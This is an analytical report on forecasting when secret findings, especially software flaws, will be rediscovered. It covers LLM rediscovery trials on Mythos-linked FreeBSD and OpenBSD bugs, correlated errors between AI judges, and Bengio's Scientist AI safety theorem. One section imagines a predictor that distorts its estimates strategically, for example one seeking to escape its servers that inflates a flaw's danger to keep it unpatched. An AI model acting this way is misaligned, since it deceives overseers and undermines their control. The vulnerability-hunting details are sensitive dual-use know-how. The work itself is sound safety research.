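Ajith and colleagues also had models generate a year of imaginary papers, which were less varied and less novel than what people wrote in the same period. A predictor that forecasts rediscovery by simulating what other researchers will do may therefore be most wrong about unusual findings, because it will simulate too few people taking unusual approaches.

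#### When are two findings the same?

How a forecast is worded can affect its score more than the forecaster's skill does. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, models proposed five ideas for a research topic, and a judge checked whether papers from the next few months matched any of them. When the models were given a summary of recent work, the small model Qwen2.5-7B got at least one match 94.9% of the time, compared with 75.6% for the much larger GPT-4.1. The small model's ideas were broader, and broad ideas match more papers, but it isn't clear from the study how much of the gap this explains.

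The difference between a paper that matches a prediction and one that doesn't can be small. In one example, a model predicted a system that would automatically search for ways around a chatbot's safety rules, planning its tactics over several messages. The judge accepted a paper whose system chose from seven known attacks, but rejected another whose system discovered its own strategies. A custodian faces the same problem when deciding what counts as rediscovering the library flaw.

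#### Can training improve the forecasts?

CUSP tested general-purpose models, and a purpose-built predictor such as Scientist AI might do better. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) gave models two research ideas and asked which would score higher on a given benchmark. After training on about 10,600 such pairs, a small model with 8 billion parameters was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.

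The task is much easier than predicting a date, because the model only has to choose between two ideas that already exist and have already been tested. The main test also uses ideas from the same years as the training data, so it doesn't show whether the skill lasts as a field changes. In a further test on newer papers from other areas, the model kept some of its skill.

*Hakken* (2026) trains a system on scientific relations known up to 1990, 2000 or 2010 and measures how many later discoveries it predicts. Discoveries made soon after the cutoff are easier to predict than later ones, and the decline is almost the same for all three cutoffs. This offers some reassurance that the pattern is stable over time, so a custodian could have more confidence in a forecast for the next two years than in one for the next ten. But AI systems did little of the research in any of those periods, and the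 pattern may not hold once they do a large part of it.

### What base rates could a forecaster start from?

Forecasters usually start with how often similar events have happened, then adjust for the case at hand. For software flaws, the standard starting points are two studies from 2017, but they cover a period when people did nearly all the searching.

Herr, Schneier and Morris, in *Taking Stock* (2017), examined more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including the Firefox and Chromium browsers and Android. They estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws have at least two independent discoverers within a year. Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), studied about 200 secret flaws with working exploits. After a year, outsiders had discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of them.

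Differences between these samples could explain much of the gap. Many people search popular browsers for rewards, and they report what they find. The flaws in the RAND study came from people who wanted to keep them secret and had probably held on to the ones they thought others would miss. RAND also counted only public disclosures, so it couldn't count people who found the same flaw and kept it secret. A custodian's predictor might find either kind of flaw, so the custodian would have to decide which sample the finding resembles.

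In the decision model, the estimates from both studies favour withholding. The expected harm from withholding is 2.9 to 3.9 million dollars if the chance of rediscovery is a constant 15% to 20% a year, and 1.1 million if it is 5.7%, compared with 10 million for publishing. Outsiders would have to make discoveries roughly four or five times as fast to raise the chance from 15% or 20% to the break-even point of about 55%. AI tools could plausibly speed them up that much, and the shop flaw that Anand and ten others reported within six weeks suggests that they already have for some flaws.

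#### The lag of open-weight models

The time openly available models take to catch up could give a more current base rate. If only one company's model can find the library flaw, few others are likely to find it soon. Once a similarly able model is free to download, anyone can search the same code without a company watching for misuse. In April 2026, Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor put this lag at "something like six months" for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, though this was his judgement and not a measurement.

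A lag of six months could change the custodian's decision. Suppose the chance of rediscovery starts at 20% a year, but an open-weight model released after six months cuts the mean remaining time to rediscovery to six months. In the decision model, the expected harm from withholding then rises from $3.9 million to $11.0 million, which makes publishing the slightly safer choice.

### Two forecasts about rivals

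Governments and companies have made similar forecasts about whole technologies rather than single findings. On 20 September 1949, the US Central Intelligence Agency estimated that the Soviet Union could have an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest and would most probably have one by mid-1953. The Soviet Union had already tested one on 29 August, about ten months before the earliest date and nearly four years before the most probable one.

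The Soviet bomb wasn't an independent discovery, because the spy Klaus Fuchs had passed on details of the American design. A forecast of how long Soviet scientists would have needed on their own could have been fairly accurate and still misled anyone planning around it. People remember this estimate because it failed so badly, so it doesn't show how often intelligence agencies predict dates that are too late. But even an "earliest possible" date can be a guess, which matters to a custodian who relies on a lower bound.

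#### How soon did others match Mythos?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, according to *Over eight months of progress in two*. Epoch AI later combined about fifteen tests of computer security skills, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. A forecaster who expected the next company to follow that trend would have predicted that it would match Mythos Preview around November.

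Twenty-three days later, on 30 April, the UK's AI Security Institute published an evaluation that found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos. Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already generally available. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete a full simulated attack on a company network, though the network had no active defences, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

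OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in the three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, so the model must already have been well under way. The UK AI Security Institute regards cyber skills as a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working without supervision. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute also concluded the gains weren't limited to one family of models. Companies that improve their models in similar ways are likely to reach similar abilities at similar times. The best evidence for a forecast would have been OpenAI's training plans, which an outside predictor couldn't see.

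A model can match another's general ability without rediscovering its findings. GPT-5.5 might be as good as Mythos at finding flaws but spend its first year finding different ones. The result shows when a capable rival could start looking, but the predictor must still estimate how long the search would take.

gentic.news' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected China to match Mythos within 12 months of April, but the article is marked as AI-generated and so is a weak source for what he said. GPT-5.5 can't settle that forecast, because OpenAI is an American company, or Stamos's, because GPT-5.5 isn't an open-weight model. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, also links to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that does as well with more help from its user, so the answer may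 depend on how much help the question allows. A custodian who asked only when China would catch up could have lost its lead in three weeks even if the forecast it received, of a year, was accurate.

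## Can rediscovery be tested by giving the problem to other models?

A custodian can run a *rediscovery trial* instead of asking a predictor for a date. In the trial, models or people who don't know the answer try to reach a finding that somebody already has. For the flaw in the file-unpacking library, the custodian could give the library's code to models that anyone can use today, run each a few hundred times, and record how often they find the flaw, what an attempt costs and how many false alarms they raise. If a free model finds the flaw in one attempt out of five, criminals could have it within days of starting to look. The secret will probably last longer if a thousand attempts fail, at least until a better model comes out.

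A trial like this takes days and doesn't rely on the predictor's opinion of its own finding. But a dispute in April 2026 over flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed that the trial's design can completely change the result.

### The dispute over Mythos's flaws

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's search, which was fairly simple. Each agent received a program, a short request to find a vulnerability, and one file to concentrate on. Mythos Preview ranked the files beforehand, and another agent checked the reports afterwards. Two of the flaws it found became the main test cases. The one in the FreeBSD operating system is a familiar kind of error, in which code copies incoming data into a fixed-size space without checking that it fits. The one in OpenBSD, a related system, is much subtler and had gone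 unnoticed for 27 years.

AISLE, a company that sells a competing system, argued that far cheaper models could do much of the same analysis. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight models the flawed FreeBSD function on its own, with a note on its role and on which data came from the network. All eight detected the flaw in a single answer, including one small enough to run on a home computer. Only one of the eight fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, and another described that code as robust.

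A reader then pointed out that one of the models also reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort ran six models three times on each version, and they reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the original and in 12 of 18 on the repaired one. A report of a flaw from these models therefore multiplies the odds that the function is flawed by only 1.5, which is little help to someone who doesn't already know whether it is.

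Semgrep, which sells a code scanner, objected in *Needles and haystacks* (2026) that AISLE's prompts had described how the flaw works. It tested five models eight times each, on the whole file and then on the function alone, and concluded that none could find either flaw without extremely revealing hints. That conclusion depends partly on strict scoring. No run on the FreeBSD function earned full marks, but Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 explained part of the mechanism in all eight runs each.

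In its next test, AISLE didn't point the model to the flaw. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a scanner that takes one file at a time. A model writes a briefing on the file, searches it using worked examples of common memory errors, and reviews its own reports over several rounds. After trying the scanner on the file with the known flaw, AISLE ran it on FreeBSD's whole kernel, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of reports survived the review. AISLE examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked and found several real bugs. All this work cost less than $100. Fort expects the scanner to detect the known flaw in any directory that contains it, but in a real search someone would also have to pick it out of hundreds of reports.

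Other groups tried variations. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, people chose the file, a model divided it into pieces, and a separate agent examined each piece. David and Gervais (2026) ran the most controlled trial in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, using six flaws, three models and three attempts at each flaw. They gave the models the right file but hid the answer, and judged every report by hand. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 files with two open-weight models.

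The table compares their results for the FreeBSD flaw:

| Test | What the models received | Runs that identified the flaw | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, single question | The function and a note on its role | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 runs on the repaired version |
| Semgrep, function | The function | 24 of 40, all partial | Not reported |
| Semgrep, file | The whole file | 2 of 40, both partial | Not reported |
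| Vidoc Security | The whole file, in pieces | 6 of 6 | Not reported |
| David and Gervais | The affected files | 4 of 9 | No repaired version tested |
| Fort, scanner | The whole file | 13 of 18 | 1 of 18 runs on the repaired version |
| clearbluejar | About 50 files | 0 of 2 | 29 of 30 accepted findings in one run |

The tests used different models, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but some models appear in more than one row. Kimi K2 found the flaw in all three repeated runs when Fort gave it the isolated function, but in none of three attempts when David and Gervais gave it the affected files.

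A methodical search can partly replace a hint. When Semgrep gave Claude Opus 4.6 the whole OpenBSD file, it missed the flaw in all eight runs. Vidoc Security had an agent look at every piece of the file, without pointing it to the function, and the same model found the flaw in all three runs. GPT-5.4 failed all three times with the same set-up. Searching every piece also produces more false alarms. The model divided the FreeBSD file into 42 pieces, so even a false alarm on one piece in ten would produce about four for that file.

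Single runs can also mislead. In clearbluejar's first run, one model dismissed the flaw, citing a safety check that wasn't in the code. It then spotted the flaw in all 17 further scans of the file. The other model found the flaw but reached no verdict on whether it was real, and its review accepted the flaw in 11 of 14 repeat tries. The false alarms were more persistent, until an added check on whether an attacker could reach the suspect code cut the accepted findings from 30 to 5.

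#### When the model finds a different flaw

In David and Gervais's test, GPT-5.5 found the assigned flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, at a total cost of about $61, and Kimi K2 never found it. A model they call Claude Opus 4.7 found it once, but its technical identifier is that of Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, so the result is probably weak evidence about Opus 4.7. The three models submitted 53 reports in total, and only six matched the assigned flaw. Most failures happened because the model settled too early on other suspicious code.

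Some of those other reports may describe real flaws. GPT-5.5 once found a different Mythos-linked flaw from the one it was supposed to find. The researchers rightly counted this as a failure, but the flaw might have been just as useful to an attacker. A trial that counts only exact matches estimates how long a particular flaw will stay secret, but if attackers can easily find something equally useful, publishing that flaw gives them little uplift.

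### How much should the trial give away?

Knowing where to look may be most of the finding. Carlini and colleagues spent just under $20,000 on about a thousand runs over OpenBSD. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. If both figures are close to those limits, somebody who knew which run to make would have saved about 99.75% of the money. (The comparison is a little unfair, because the other runs produced several dozen more findings.)

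A custodian can measure the value of this knowledge by running the same trial with progressively stronger hints:

| What the models receive | What the success rate measures |
|---|---|
| The library's full code and a request to find flaws | The whole search, which is closest to independent rediscovery |
| The right file | The search within a file, once someone has chosen it |
| The right function | Whether a model recognises the flaw when looking straight at it |
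| The function and the general type of flaw | Whether a model can work out the details from a vague description |

At every level, the models should also receive repaired code or similar safe code, so the custodian can count false alarms. Even the hardest level gives the models a hint, since an outsider wouldn't know this library was worth searching.

The easier levels also show how much a partial release would give away. For a flaw like FreeBSD's, naming the affected function could reveal nearly as much as publishing everything, even if the custodian left out how to trigger the flaw.

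Splitting the search into stages also makes rare successes easier to measure. Suppose agents choose the right file in 5% of attempts and find the flaw in 20% of attempts on that file. The overall success rate is then 1%. A few hundred runs could estimate both rates reasonably well, but the same number of runs on the whole library would produce only a handful of successes.

The people running the trial shouldn't know the answer either, because they can easily give it away by encouraging the model at the right moment. Niels Provos, who added the flawed code to OpenBSD in 1998, describes on APNIC's blog how he got public models to find the flaw again. His first automated run located the flaw but didn't confirm it, and he then steered another model through the confirmation.

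*Code-Augur* (2026) reports that an agent using the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro took 2.25 hours and $1.39 to find a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that Mythos had first reported. This shows that rediscovery can be cheap, but a custodian would also need to count failed attempts to estimate a success rate.

### Turning a success rate into a time

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. For *n* independent attempts with success rate *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

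To estimate the rediscovery time, the custodian also needs *r*, the number of attempts attackers will make each year. If those attempts are spread evenly, the mean rediscovery time is about 1/(*p* × *r*) years. With *p* at 1%, that is one year for 100 attempts a year and five years for 20. In the decision model, publishing and withholding tied at a mean rediscovery time of 1.25 years, which corresponds to 80 attempts a year. The custodian can therefore ask whether attackers will make more than 80 attempts a year on this library, using models about as good as these, instead of asking when they will find the flaw.

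That is still a guess, but a more concrete one. The library's maintainers could help by counting the AI-written reports they receive, including the wrong ones, since each is a sign that someone is searching. Attackers don't send reports, so the count would only show how much attention the library gets.

Attempts are also unlikely to be evenly spread over time. Someone who decides to search the library can run 100 attempts in a day, so most of the rediscovery time is spent waiting for somebody to start. If one group a year makes 100 attempts, each group has a 63% chance of success, and the mean rediscovery time is about 1.6 years instead of one. In the decision model, this increase is enough to change the answer from publishing to withholding.

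The attempts also aren't fully independent, because copies of one model tend to miss the same things. Suppose the 1% is an average over two equally likely cases. In one, the model has a 2% chance of finding this sort of flaw on each attempt, and in the other it can't find it at all. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is then 43%, compared with 63% if the attempts were independent. A few attempts with each of many models would reveal more about these shared blind spots than many attempts with one.

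A few failures are weak evidence that a model can't rediscover a finding. A model with a 1% success rate will fail three times in a row 97% of the time, so the three attempts per flaw in David and Gervais's trial were too few to reliably detect rates that low, as they acknowledge. Rejecting a 1% success rate at the usual 5% significance level takes about 300 failures in a row.

The trial also measures only today's models. If a new open-weight model raised the success rate from 0.1% to 5%, the mean rediscovery time at 100 attempts a year would fall from ten years to about ten weeks. The custodian can run the trial on models from successive years to see how fast the success rate is rising, but it still has to guess when the next model will come out, based on little more than rough estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind.

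### Can models rediscover scientific findings?

Rediscovery trials also work for research that needs only a computer. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) took three recent papers about how AI systems work and divided each paper's findings into about ten parts. They gave AI agents the research question and the experimental materials, withheld the results and switched off web access. In their system, Station, six agents choose their own directions, run experiments and read each other's papers, while a supervising agent discourages them from changing topic too soon.

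Station recovered 62.7% of the findings on average. Two other research systems recovered between 14% and 21%, although they used models from the same group and had the same total time for experiments. A custodian who tried only one of the weaker systems would have badly underestimated what outsiders could do with models they already have. Station did best on findings that came directly from early experiments, and often missed those that required building on an earlier result. How much a finding builds on earlier results may therefore help predict how long it will stay secret.

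#### Did the models already know the answer?

As in the forecasting tests, a model may have memorized the answer, so Carlini and colleagues prefer to test models on flaws that nobody knows about. Memorization probably didn't affect the FreeBSD tests much, since several of the successful models came out in 2025, before the flaw was public. It is a bigger concern for Du and Chung's test, because one of the three papers in it appeared at a 2025 conference, and Station recovered more of that paper (75.8%) than of the other two. But the two rival systems used similar models and recovered at most 19.2% of the same paper, so memorization can't easily explain most of Station's success.

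Two further tasks, for which Du and Chung had no particular paper in mind, provide better evidence. Some of the agents' findings closely matched papers that human researchers released after the models' training data ended. In one case, the agents and a later paper both found that a method for passing a hidden preference from one language model to another works best at a medium setting and fails at a high one. These rediscoveries are independent, but Du and Chung picked them out of the agents' output by hand, so they don't provide a success rate.

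Another way to rule out memory is to train a model only on old text. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* trained a model on writing from before 1900, then showed it evidence such as the photoelectric effect and had it reason about why the physics of its time couldn't explain it. The model scored 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation, and a later version did better. But the test gave the model a strong hint by supplying observations already known to overturn that physics, which a physicist in 1900 had to pick out from many other puzzles.

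These models are also small, because there isn't much old text. *GPT-1905*, whose training text stops just before Einstein's paper on special relativity, has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens (word fragments). The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* describes a larger one, talkie, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens. If such a model failed to reach relativity, its size could be the reason, rather than the difficulty of the idea.

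Early-cutoff models could still help check whether success rates can be converted into rediscovery times. Researchers could test talkie on 50 discoveries made between 1931 and 1950 and see whether the ones it reaches most often were made soonest. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Without one, a custodian has no evidence that people will rediscover a finding with a 10% success rate sooner than one with a 1% rate.

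### Testing a finding that must stay secret

A secret finding is ideal for a rediscovery trial because it can't be in any model's training data, but the trial may reveal it. If the custodian uses a commercial model, every prompt goes to another company's computers. A strong hint would reveal the flaw's location to that company, and a successful attempt would leave a description of the flaw in its records. Mixing the flawed function with 200 harmless ones would hide which one the custodian cares about, but only until the model found the flaw.

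The safer choice is to run open-weight models on isolated machines, though this leaves out the strongest models that attackers might use. The custodian could estimate the difference by testing both kinds of model on similar flaws that became public after the models' training ended. If a commercial model finds those flaws five times as often as an open-weight model, and the open-weight model finds the secret flaw 1% of the time, this suggests a rate of roughly 5% for the commercial model. The estimate will be poor if the secret flaw is unusual, as a predictor's most valuable findings may well be.

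Rediscovery is even harder to test for findings that need laboratory work. A model can suggest experiments, and a custodian that has already done them can supply the results. If the model reaches a biological mechanism after 12 experiments that take six weeks each, a laboratory doing them one after another would need about 72 weeks. The actual time could be much longer, because experiments often fail for practical reasons, as they did for most of the beginners in the biology trial. The custodian also can supply results only for experiments it has done, so it may accidentally lead the model to repeat its own line of research.

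## Can a model reliably judge findings that it produced itself?

A rediscovery trial replaces one of the predictor's estimates with a measurement. The custodian still has to ask the predictor how criminals might use a finding and how much damage they would do, and both answers depend on how well the predictor understands the finding.

This circularity could cause three kinds of error. In *shared ignorance*, the predictor lacks knowledge of a danger and so omits it from both its account of the finding and its assessment. In *distorted judgement*, it has the relevant knowledge but misjudges the finding because the finding is its own. A system with goals of its own could also give *strategic answers*, reporting false numbers to get a finding released or suppressed. A remedy for one error may do nothing about the others, since even a perfectly honest predictor can lack knowledge of a danger.

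### Shared ignorance

Suppose many hospitals run a backup program that contains an old copy of the file-unpacking library. Hardly anyone knows the copy is there, so almost nobody repairs it, and the predictor has no information about it either. The predictor's estimate of the criminal group's chances used a 40% chance that the hospital hadn't yet repaired its servers. For the backup program, that chance would be 90%. The group's chance of success would then be 4.5% with the flaw secret and 15.8% with it public, so the uplift would be about 11 percentage points instead of 5.

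Asking the predictor to check its work won't fix this, because the Explainer can't propose a statement about the backup program if nothing in its data points to that program. The error also tends to go in one direction, since overlooking a route to misuse usually makes uplift look too small, and overlooking a route to discovery makes the rediscovery time look too long.

Calibration partly solves this problem. Suppose that 30% of past flaws had a hidden route of this kind. A well-calibrated predictor would account for this by reporting an uplift of about 6.9 points for each similar flaw. That figure would be correct on average but too high for 70% of the flaws and much too low for the rest, and the custodian still wouldn't know which ones to worry about.

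#### How much does a second judge help?

An obvious remedy is to have another model or a person check the assessment. How much this helps depends on *correlated error*, the tendency of two judges to be wrong on the same cases. Suppose each judge misses 10% of dangerous findings. If their errors are independent, they both miss only 1%. More generally, if each judge misses a share *p* and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

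*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 10% and ρ at 0.5, that is 1% + 4.5%, or 5.5%.

| Correlation between the judges' errors | Dangerous findings that both miss | Share of one judge's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 7.8% | 23% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

Adding more judges may not help much either. Suppose all models miss the same 5% of dangers, because nobody has written about them, and each model independently misses another 5% of the rest. Each then misses about 10% overall. Two together miss 5.2%, and ten still miss 5.0%.

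#### Do language models make the same mistakes?

The largest study of this question is by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Across 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on a second leaderboard, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

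Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, as did models with the same underlying design. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, since two strong models that both gave the correct answer would both be marked wrong. Still, a custodian who wants a strong second judge may have to accept one that shares more of the predictor's errors.

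*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) counts the cases where both models give the same wrong answer as a share of all cases where at least one is wrong. This measure is more useful to the custodian than Kim and colleagues', which doesn't show how often the second model is wrong when the first one is. For the two judges above, the share would be about 5% if their errors were independent and 38% if the correlation were 0.5. The study also uses other models' answers to the same questions to estimate how much agreement to expect, because a question with a plausible wrong answer can lead otherwise dissimilar models to the same mistake.

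Correlated errors can make voting less useful than it seems. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Fifteen models with independent errors would reach 95% by majority vote even if each were right only 70% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of them the vote failed to select a correct answer that at least one model had given. If one model out of 15 warns of a danger, the custodian should therefore investigate before letting the others outvote it.

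There is also some evidence from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors, defined as probability minus outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), had an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models.

That error correlation overstates how many mistakes the models share, because both models' errors are measured against the same outcomes. Suppose two models assign a probability of 30% to every question, and 30% of the events happen. Both models are perfectly calibrated, yet their errors have a correlation of 1.

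All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a better sign of a shared mistake. Averaging their forecasts would still leave a bias of about 11 points. If a custodian asked whether another group will publish the flaw within a year, this bias would make rediscovery look too likely. The custodian could also ask whether a year will pass without another group publishing it. If the two answers add up to much more than 100%, the model is biased towards "yes" however the question is worded.

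Human reviewers may share some of these biases, since models learn from human writing. Spiro found a correlation of 0.87 across five subject areas between the models' average bias and that of human forecasters on questions resolved before ChatGPT's release. This is weak evidence because it rests on five data points, and the resemblance disappeared for later questions.

None of these studies measured how often two models overlook the same route to misuse, so the correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration. But their results give the custodian little reason to assume that a second model's errors are independent of the first's.

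### Distorted judgement

A predictor that had every relevant fact might still assess its own finding differently from someone else's. Kim and colleagues tested something close to this by using one model as a judge and marking other models' answers against its own. The judges gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. Kim and colleagues link this to earlier research on models that favour their own output.

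Shared mistakes could explain this result without any favouritism. If the judge and another model make the same mistake, the judge marks it as correct. A model that marked its own answers this way would give itself 100% however many were wrong. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the models lack the same knowledge than that the judge's judgement is distorted.

Some results from earlier sections suggest that models overrate their own work. The agents in *The Little Scientist* usually predicted higher scores than their algorithms achieved, and Claude rated the software flaws it found too high three times as often as too low. But neither comparison included the models' ratings of other people's work, so the models may overrate everyone's work. A custodian could check by mixing the predictor's findings with similar ones from other sources, rewriting them all in one format, and comparing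 the predictor's ratings with those of outside experts. If the predictor overrates both groups equally, the cause isn't that it produced the findings.

A model's ability to judge its own accuracy also depends on the type of question. GPT-5.4 did this much better on questions about mechanisms than on questions about whether an advance would occur, so good self-assessment on technical questions isn't evidence of good self-assessment on questions about attackers.

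#### Does knowing the answer make a finding look obvious?

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. A predictor that has a full description of the library flaw might make a similar mistake and judge that any competent team would notice it. If it forecast a mean rediscovery time of one year when the true figure was three, the custodian in the decision model would publish, at a cost of 10 million dollars instead of 5.4 million.

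Models may make this mistake when they judge their own findings, but that is a conjecture. The rediscovery trials showed that models find a flaw far more often when they are looking directly at the affected function. This is evidence of how hard the search is, but not of how hard a model thinks it is. The opposite mistake is also plausible, because a model that overrates its own work might think a finding is more original than it is and forecast too long a rediscovery time.

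A fairly simple experiment could test whether hindsight inflates the predictor's forecasts. Researchers could take 100 known flaws and measure how often a particular model finds each one. They could then ask the predictor to forecast those rates, giving it a full explanation of half the flaws and only the type and file of the other half. In both cases the predictor would know that a flaw exists, which is real evidence that someone could find one. If only the forecasts based on full explanations were too high, hindsight would be the likely cause.

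Scientist AI may be partly protected against favouring its own findings. The predictor keeps no memory between queries, and a factual statement has the same form whoever proposed it, so a finding doesn't have to be labelled as the predictor's own. The predictor could still show hindsight bias, because it has to read the finding to assess it.

### Strategic answers

A system with goals might deliberately bias its estimates. It could understate the danger of findings that its users want to publish, but it could also overstate a danger. For example, a model that had acquired the goal of escaping from its servers might exaggerate the uplift of a flaw in those servers, so that the custodian keeps the flaw secret and fewer people work on repairing it.

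A small change in the predictor's estimate can reverse the decision to withhold a finding. In the guardrail example, the probability of a disaster was 0.20% with release and 0.10% without, and the system withheld the finding. If the predictor had reported 0.13% instead of 0.20%, the system would have released it. Disasters are too rare for anyone to detect the difference from outcomes.

The Scientist AI design is meant to remove the incentive through consequence-invariance, the rule that training never rewards or selects a predictor for the actual or expected effects of its answers. Training uses a fixed dataset and scores the predictor on how closely its answers match the ideal posterior. In an April 2026 interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio said the predictor "is not trained by reinforcement learning", which rewards a model for the results of its outputs.

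This rule prohibits some things that a custodian might consider good practice, such as running five versions of the predictor for a year and keeping the one whose released forecasts came true most often. Choosing this way favours any version whose answers help make its forecasts come true. The custodian may still add the year's outcomes to the data for a new training run, where they count as evidence about the world.

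Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the rule, which requires training to treat two predictors alike if they differ only in how they label futures that are equally likely beforehand. Suppose a number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step, and that announcing a higher chance of an upward move makes that move more likely. A predictor that satisfies the condition can't steer the number towards 10 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally towards −10. But it could still steer the number towards zero, because swapping up and down leaves zero unchanged.

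The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which Bengio and colleagues don't analyse. They also leave the exact relationship between the plain rule and the mathematical condition to future work, and they say it is hard to certify that a predictor meets the condition by testing it from the outside. A custodian would need to inspect how the developers trained the predictor as well as its answers.

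#### The safety theorem

Removing the incentive doesn't rule out a dangerous predictor that arises by accident, and the theorem is about how likely that is. A predictor counts as dangerous if all its answers together, after the guardrail's checks, would raise the log-odds of the harmful event *H* by more than the limit *A*<sub>safe</sub>. Bengio and colleagues sort possible predictors into bands by their training scores, so that those in one band fit the ideal posterior about equally well. They then show that

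probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>

*R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the predictor's settings are still random. Training can multiply that share by at most *C*<sub>bad</sub> within any band. If *R*<sub>shell</sub> is one in a billion and *C*<sub>bad</sub> is 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. But if *R*<sub>shell</sub> is one in 1,000, the same *C*<sub>bad</sub> gives a limit of 100%.

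The proof takes a few lines if we assume that *C*<sub>bad</sub> exists. Showing that *C*<sub>bad</sub> and *R*<sub>shell</sub> are both small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. They expect *C*<sub>bad</sub> to be small because no training signal points towards dangerous predictors, and *R*<sub>shell</sub> to be small because serious harm would take many wrong answers that fit together.

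Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where serious harm to 100 users requires 100 wrong safety judgements for each user. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They present this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

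A publishing decision can depend on far fewer answers. By the same rough calculation, if a disaster needed only one wrong answer, one predictor in 100 could cause it. Bengio and colleagues restrict their argument to harms that need many wrong safety judgements or very large errors. Reporting 0.13% instead of 0.20% for one finding is a single error, and not a very large one, so a disaster that follows from it may fall outside the argument. The training rule would still remove the incentive to slightly distort that answer, but the theorem would give no reason to think that an accidental error of this size is unlikely.

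Many wrong answers can also have a single cause. A predictor that underestimates how quickly criminals turn a published flaw into an attack could underestimate the danger of all 400 flaws it finds in a month. These errors would be consistent with one another without any plan behind them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their sparsity argument weakens if dangerous errors lie along directions in which a predictor can vary a lot without much change in its training score. Researchers could check for this by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar scores. Finding many would mean that *R*<sub>shell</sub> isn't small, but finding none wouldn't prove that it is.

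#### What honesty leaves unsolved

The theorem measures danger using the ideal posterior, but Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the data contain enough information for that posterior to recognise the relevant hazards. For shared ignorance, this gap matters even more than the argument's omission of honest mistakes and human misuse.

If the data contain no evidence that hospitals' backup program includes the library, the ideal posterior will underestimate the risk too. A predictor that matched it exactly would underestimate the uplift by more than half, yet would still count as honest and could count as safe. So the argument, if sound, does a lot to address strategic answers but very little to address shared ignorance. More training on the same data wouldn't help, because it would only bring the predictor closer to a posterior that also lacks the information.

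The argument also assumes that nobody has chosen the data or the prior to steer the predictor towards harmful answers, and it covers only one predictor at a time. Future work would need to establish whether its guarantees hold when several predictors interact, so a custodian who adds a second Scientist AI as a reviewer can't assume that the theorem applies to the two together.

A custodian who uses an ordinary language model can't rely on the theorem, because such models learn to imitate people and their developers then reward them for particular kinds of answers. Bengio and colleagues specify that a Scientist AI predictor doesn't start from an existing language model, although they think experiments that start from one could provide useful evidence.

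### Does the predictor report everything it has learned?

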